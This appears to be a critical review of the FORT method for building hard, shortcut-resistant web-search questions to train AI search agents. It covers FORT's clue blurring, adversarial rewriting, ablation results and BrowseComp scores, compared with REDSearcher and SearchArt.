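Few pages state the age difference between a scholar and an advisor, so searching for it is unlikely to help. The solver has to identify both people, look up their birth years and subtract. Checking this clue may therefore take two searches, which raises evidence dispersion, in the terms of the formal account. The clue about the lyrics takes only one page to check, but the solver must know which song to look up.

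A language model then judges each fact separately and favors those that fit many things. For *The Matrix*, it would choose "an English-language science fiction film" over a description of people living in a reality simulated by machines. The model can only estimate how many things fit a clue, since nobody can count them all on the web. Many distinctive clues evidently still get through, because about 40% of the clues in finished FORT questions led to searches with only one or two plausible candidates.

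Finally, an agent writes the question. It selects part of the network, picks the answer and drops any facts the question doesn't need. It replaces the names of intermediate entities with phrases such as "the institution" or "the work", and blurs the remaining names and numbers with the five strategies in the earlier table. The clues should identify the answer only when combined.

### Attacking each draft

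The adversary, a strong search agent, now tries to answer the draft question. If it succeeds in fewer than about 30 search calls, the system treats the draft as prone to shortcuts, uses the agent's trajectory to find the clues that revealed the answer too early, and weakens them. If the agent fails, the system looks for clues that are too vague and makes them more specific. Each draft gets at most one rewrite.

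The draft about a film director was too easy, because the aviation incident and the running time were almost enough to identify the film. The rewrite changed three details:

| Detail | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Running time in minutes | A three-digit number whose digits add up to 10 | A three-digit number whose digits add up to a multiple of 5 |
| Who shot down the target | The Soviet Union | A certain country during the Cold War |
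| Where the target set out from | A place with four runways | A certain international airport |

The original clues probably refer to Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which left Kennedy airport in New York in 1983. The new wording also fits airliners that Israel shot down in 1973 and the United States shot down in 1988, so it no longer gives the year. The clue about running time also fits more answers now, with 20 possible lengths below 200 minutes instead of ten.

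These changes remove the shortcut, but the solver now has to rely mostly on the unchanged clues, which are a plot about business schemes and a growing scam, and a composer who plays a keyboard instrument. Plenty of films might fit those clues. Deng and colleagues don't name the intended one, so it is hard to check whether the revised question still has only one answer.

Another draft was so vague that an unrelated person also fitted its clues. It asked for a politician who died 61 years after their birth year, had received several threats, and had been minister for economic affairs and communications. The politician's party was the junior partner in a coalition. The draft placed the party's headquarters in "a certain European capital", said the larger party was founded in "a certain year", and called the place where the politician was a minister "a region".

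The system changed the capital to "the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe", the year to "the mid-20th century" and the region to "a federated state". The first description probably fits only Berlin and Vienna. The solver has more to search for, but the question still doesn't name the party, the state or the politician.

### How often the repairs worked

Deng and colleagues ran the adversary again after the rewrites. They report that 70% of the shortcut-prone drafts no longer had the problem, and that the agent correctly answered 40% of the drafts it had failed before.

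| Draft | Version | Solving cost (calls) | Answer hit time | Answer-before-evidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-prone | Original | 28.7 | 5.4 | 15.7% |
| Shortcut-prone | Rewritten | 55.6 | 12.1 | 12.4% |
| Initially unsolved | Rewritten | 87.2 | 21.2 | 1.7% |

The rewritten shortcut-prone questions took almost twice as many calls, and the answer appeared more than twice as late. Their answer-before-evidence rate fell only slightly, as expected, since weakening a clue doesn't make the subject less familiar. The low rate in the last row is also unsurprising, because a model that could guess the answer would probably have solved the original draft.

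Some of the improvement may be due to chance. An agent's searches vary between attempts, so a draft that took few calls the first time may take more the second time, even with the same wording. An agent may also solve a question on its second attempt after failing on the first. Deng and colleagues describe a second attempt only for the rewritten drafts. Running the original drafts a second time would show how much of the improvement came from rewriting. Chance is unlikely to explain all of the doubling in search calls, but it could account for a fair part of the 40%.

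FORT uses the 30-call threshold only to decide which drafts to rewrite, so a question that is still too easy after rewriting can end up in the training data. A question that no agent solves contributes nothing to training, because FORT trains only on successful trajectories.

### What the rewriting did to the questions' quality

A harder question is useful only if its answer is correct and no other answer fits, so three annotators with graduate research training checked 150 questions. Of these, 50 had needed no rewrite, 50 were successful repairs of shortcut-prone drafts, and 50 were successful repairs of drafts that had gone unsolved. They checked both the original and rewritten versions of each repaired question without knowing which was which.

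| Questions | Correct answer | Evidence supports it | Only one answer | Unambiguous wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a rewrite | 96% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| Shortcut-prone, before | 98% | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| Shortcut-prone, after | 94% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Initially unsolved, before | 88% | 86% | 72% | 74% |
| Initially unsolved, after | 94% | 92% | 90% | 88% |

Making the easy drafts harder slightly reduced their quality on all four measures. For example, the number with unambiguous wording fell from 49 to 46 out of 50, and the number with a correct answer fell from 49 to 47. These differences are too small for us to be certain they are real, but they are in the expected direction, because a vaguer clue fits at least as many answers as the original.

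Rewriting helped the unsolved drafts more. The number with only one answer rose from 36 to 45 out of 50, so many of these drafts had been faulty as well as difficult.

The audit covers only successful repairs, so it doesn't show how sound the other 30% of the shortcut-prone drafts were after rewriting. The samples are also small, so if 46 of 50 questions pass a check, the true rate could plausibly be between about 81% and 97%.

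### Removing the controls

To test the controls, Deng and colleagues built versions of the dataset without some of them and gave a search agent 3,000 questions from each version. In one experiment they removed six controls one after another: the rings, the obscure roots, the derived facts, the varied sources, the preference for weak clues, and the blurring. In another they removed one control at a time and kept the rest.

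| Version | Correct answers | Solving cost (calls) | Answer hit time | Answer-before-evidence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All controls | 64.2% | 92.3 | 16.1 | 12.7% |
| Without obscure roots | 72.0% | 76.4 | 13.0 | 15.3% |
| Without derived facts | 67.3% | 78.6 | 14.2 | 13.7% |
| Without blurring | 78.8% | 72.7 | 9.3 | 14.8% |
| Without any of the six | 92.0% | 30.7 | 4.5 | 26.1% |

Without the six controls, the agent answered nearly every question and used a third as many calls. Its accuracy rose by 27.8 points. Removing only blurring raised accuracy by 14.6 points, the largest effect of the three controls tested separately.

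Deng and colleagues say that each control affects the risk it was designed for, but their results only partly support this. Choosing obscure roots should mainly prevent answers from memory, and removing that control did raise the answer-before-evidence rate the most. But removing blurring led to a rate only half a point lower, and that difference could easily be chance. Derived facts should mainly make the agent search more, yet removing them reduced the number of calls the least of the three controls.

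The controls also seem to reinforce one another. Removing obscure roots, derived facts and blurring one at a time raised the answer-before-evidence rate by amounts that add up to 5.7 points, while removing all six controls together raised it by 13.4 points. A model may be much more likely to guess the answer when the subject is familiar and the clues are also distinctive. The three controls the team didn't test separately could also account for some of the difference.

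Part of the drop in accuracy with the controls in place may come from faulty questions rather than harder ones, because some questions may have a second valid answer that the agent gets no credit for finding. This problem affects the other measures less because they cover only correct answers, and they also show that the controls made the agent search for longer. Neither experiment tests the repair loop, which isn't one of the six controls.

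### Training an agent on the questions

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, on 40,000 successful trajectories that DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced on FORT questions. They used no reinforcement learning. The model's BrowseComp score rose from 62.9% to 83.3%. The team blocked Hugging Face during testing, which removed one source of leaked answers.

A gain this large can't be due to chance, but it doesn't show how much the shortcut controls contributed. The trained model learned from the trajectories of a much larger one, and trajectories on many other kinds of questions would probably have taught it good search habits too. *SearchArt* (Mei, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another way to build training questions, lists an earlier release of the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 83.4% on BrowseComp, which is about what the smaller model scored.

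The final score also depends on context management, which is how an agent deals with a record that has grown too long. Deng and colleagues give the agent a limited number of turns. If it hasn't answered by then, it starts again from the original question, up to five times, and keeps search results that it can reuse. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *REDSearcher* that such restarts raised their agent's score on BrowseComp from 42.1% to 57.4% with no extra training.

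Deng and colleagues also trained two older Qwen models on FORT and compared all three with other teams' agents that had started from the same models:

| Starting model | Trained on FORT | Other team's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77.2% | REDSearcher, 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 79.8% | Apodex-1.0-mini, 71.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 83.3% | BigBang-v1, 76.5% |

Using the same starting model makes the comparison fairer, but the training methods still differ. For example, REDSearcher dates from February 2026, while the DeepSeek release that produced FORT's trajectories dates from August. The 19.8-point gap in the first row could come from the questions, the newer teacher, how the agents restart, or all three.

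### Equal amounts of searching

A better comparison holds more of these things constant. Deng and colleagues made four training sets of 3,000 trajectories each, three from a pool of six open datasets and one from FORT, and used the same starting model, teacher and training method for all four. The three open sets differed in their average number of search calls, and the team chose FORT trajectories to match the highest average.

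| Training data | Solving cost (calls) | Answer hit time | Answer-before-evidence rate | BrowseComp after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open datasets | 30.0 | 4.3 | 8.7% | 55.7% |
| Open datasets | 65.0 | 7.6 | 13.4% | 59.7% |
| Open datasets | 100.0 | 10.7 | 16.1% | 60.7% |
| FORT | 100.0 | 18.9 | 9.2% | 63.9% |

When the two sets of training searches were equally long, the agent trained on FORT scored 3.2 points higher. This gap is much smaller than the 20.4-point rise for the 35B model, but it is better evidence about the questions themselves. It suggests that searches of the same length can differ in how useful they are for training, perhaps because the answer appears later in FORT's searches.

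The result is still uncertain because each BrowseComp score comes from a single run. If the scores cover all 1,266 questions, two equally good agents could score up to about 3.8 points apart by chance. That range is somewhat narrower when both agents answer the same questions, but repeating the training could also produce slightly different agents.

As the searches in the open training datasets became longer, the share in which the teacher named the answer before finding evidence almost doubled, yet the trained agent's score rose by five points. Longer searches may have taught the agent enough to outweigh any harm from these memory shortcuts, or copying searches in which the teacher guesses early and then checks carefully may do little harm.

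Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on three versions of FORT. It scored 61.9% on BrowseComp after training on the full version, 58.1% after training on the version without rings, obscure roots and derived facts, and 54.9% after training on the version without any of the six controls.

This experiment comes closer to testing the controls, because the questions come from the same pipeline. But the controls also make the searches longer, from an average of 30.7 calls for questions built with none of them to 92.3 for questions built with all of them. In the open datasets, an increase from 30 to 100 calls was associated with a five-point gain, so search length could explain much of the seven-point difference for the small model. A clearer test would be to train on FORT questions with and without the controls, with searches of equal length.

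BrowseComp questions also resemble FORT's. Both describe a hard-to-find person or thing through a set of vague clues, and an agent may simply become familiar with that kind of question. Mei and colleagues warn that training on one style of question may cause an agent to overfit to it, so their training data includes conversational requests. One is about whether to replace two 27-inch monitors with a single 32-inch one for programming, spreadsheets and occasional games.

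### Discarding questions instead of repairing them

REDSearcher and SearchArt share several of FORT's aims, but they discard most questions that fail their checks instead of rewriting them.

Chu and colleagues measure the difficulty of a question's structure by its treewidth, a number from graph theory that reflects how many unknowns a solver has to consider together. A chain of facts has a treewidth of 1 and a ring has a treewidth of 2. They estimate the reasoning effort as roughly

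*N* × *d*^(*k*+1),

where *N* is the number of steps, *d* is the number of candidates at each step and *k* is the treewidth. With five steps and ten candidates at each, the estimate is 500 for a chain and 5,000 for a ring.

Their example of a ring shows that structure alone doesn't make a question hard. It asks for the 1990 gangster film whose director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. The solver is supposed to consider the film, the director and the actress together, but one search would probably find *The Godfather Part III*, and many models could name it from memory. Because a single page can make a complex question easy, Chu and colleagues also require the evidence to be spread over several documents.

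Some of their blurred clues need a tool other than text search. A clue might describe a city as about two hours' drive west of another place, or identify a scholar by an approximate number of citations. A solver can check these clues with a map service or an academic database, but is unlikely to find them by matching keywords.

Each finished question then goes through five checks:

1. A model without tools attempts the question. If it answers correctly, the team discards the question.
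2. A program searches for the question's text. If the answer does not appear in the snippets of the top 50 results, the team discards the question.
3. A model compares the question with the evidence used to build it and looks for contradictions.
4. A strong search agent makes several attempts, and at least one has to succeed.
5. The team discards the question if the agent also found another plausible answer.

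The second check is nearly the opposite of the one in LiveBrowseComp, whose writers rejected a question if its answer appeared in the first three pages of search results. Chu and colleagues use the check to make sure that the open web contains the answer, but it also means that one search for the question's text can return the answer. The solver still has to recognize it among many other names, perhaps far down the list. REDSearcher had the second-latest hit time in the seven-dataset comparison, after FORT, so the check doesn't seem to have made answers appear especially early.

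The current version of Deng and colleagues' paper adds that the agent in that comparison solved 60.5% of the FORT questions and 59.5% of the REDSearcher ones. FORT's longer searches therefore don't simply reflect a lower success rate. FORT's averages also come from about 121 successful runs, roughly twice as many as the 29% rate in the earlier test would give. When the team used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, even failed searches were longer on FORT, averaging 169.5 calls, compared with 135.2 on REDSearcher.

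SearchArt, from a team at Huawei, starts from obscure Wikipedia entities and blurs names, dates and numbers. A model first attempts each question several times without tools, and the team removes the question or gives it lower priority if any attempt succeeds. The same model then tries with search tools. A stronger agent attempts the harder questions, and the team discards any that it never solves.

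This is simpler than FORT's repair loop, but it throws away sound questions that are too hard for the agent, along with drafts that a small change could have fixed. Repair can save some of these, though it may leave easy questions in the dataset. With either method, an agent's success shows that it can reach the stated answer, but not that it needed the planned steps.

SearchArt's measure of how widely a question's evidence is spread also has a problem. Mei and colleagues count the facts from each source, then divide the standard deviation of those counts by their mean. If a question depends on eight facts, the result is 0 whether they come from eight different pages or all from one. If seven come from one page and one from another, the result is 0.75. Mei and colleagues treat a higher value as wider dispersion, so either the printed formula differs from the one they used or their ranking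 can favor concentrated evidence.

FORT also uses a language model to choose which successful trajectories to keep for training. The selection criteria are good evidence, a variety of approaches, and concise searches with few detours. Selecting for concise searches should remove wasted effort, but it could also favor a run that found the answer with one distinctive phrase over a run that worked through the intermediate entities.

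After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on SearchArt's data, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 61.0% to 70.1% on BrowseComp and from 62.1% to 74.4% on BrowseComp-ZH. On WideSearch, which asks an agent to collect many items instead of finding one hidden answer, its score rose only from 61.1 to 64.0. The smaller gain fits the concern that agents improve most on tests that resemble their training questions, although WideSearch may be harder to improve on for other reasons.

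Neither team reports comparing agents trained with and without its controls against shortcuts. Chu and colleagues test only the extra training stages they add before fine-tuning, and Mei and colleagues compare the model before and after the whole process. Mei and colleagues also cite FORT but don't test its questions, so the evidence here for FORT's controls comes only from the team that designed them.
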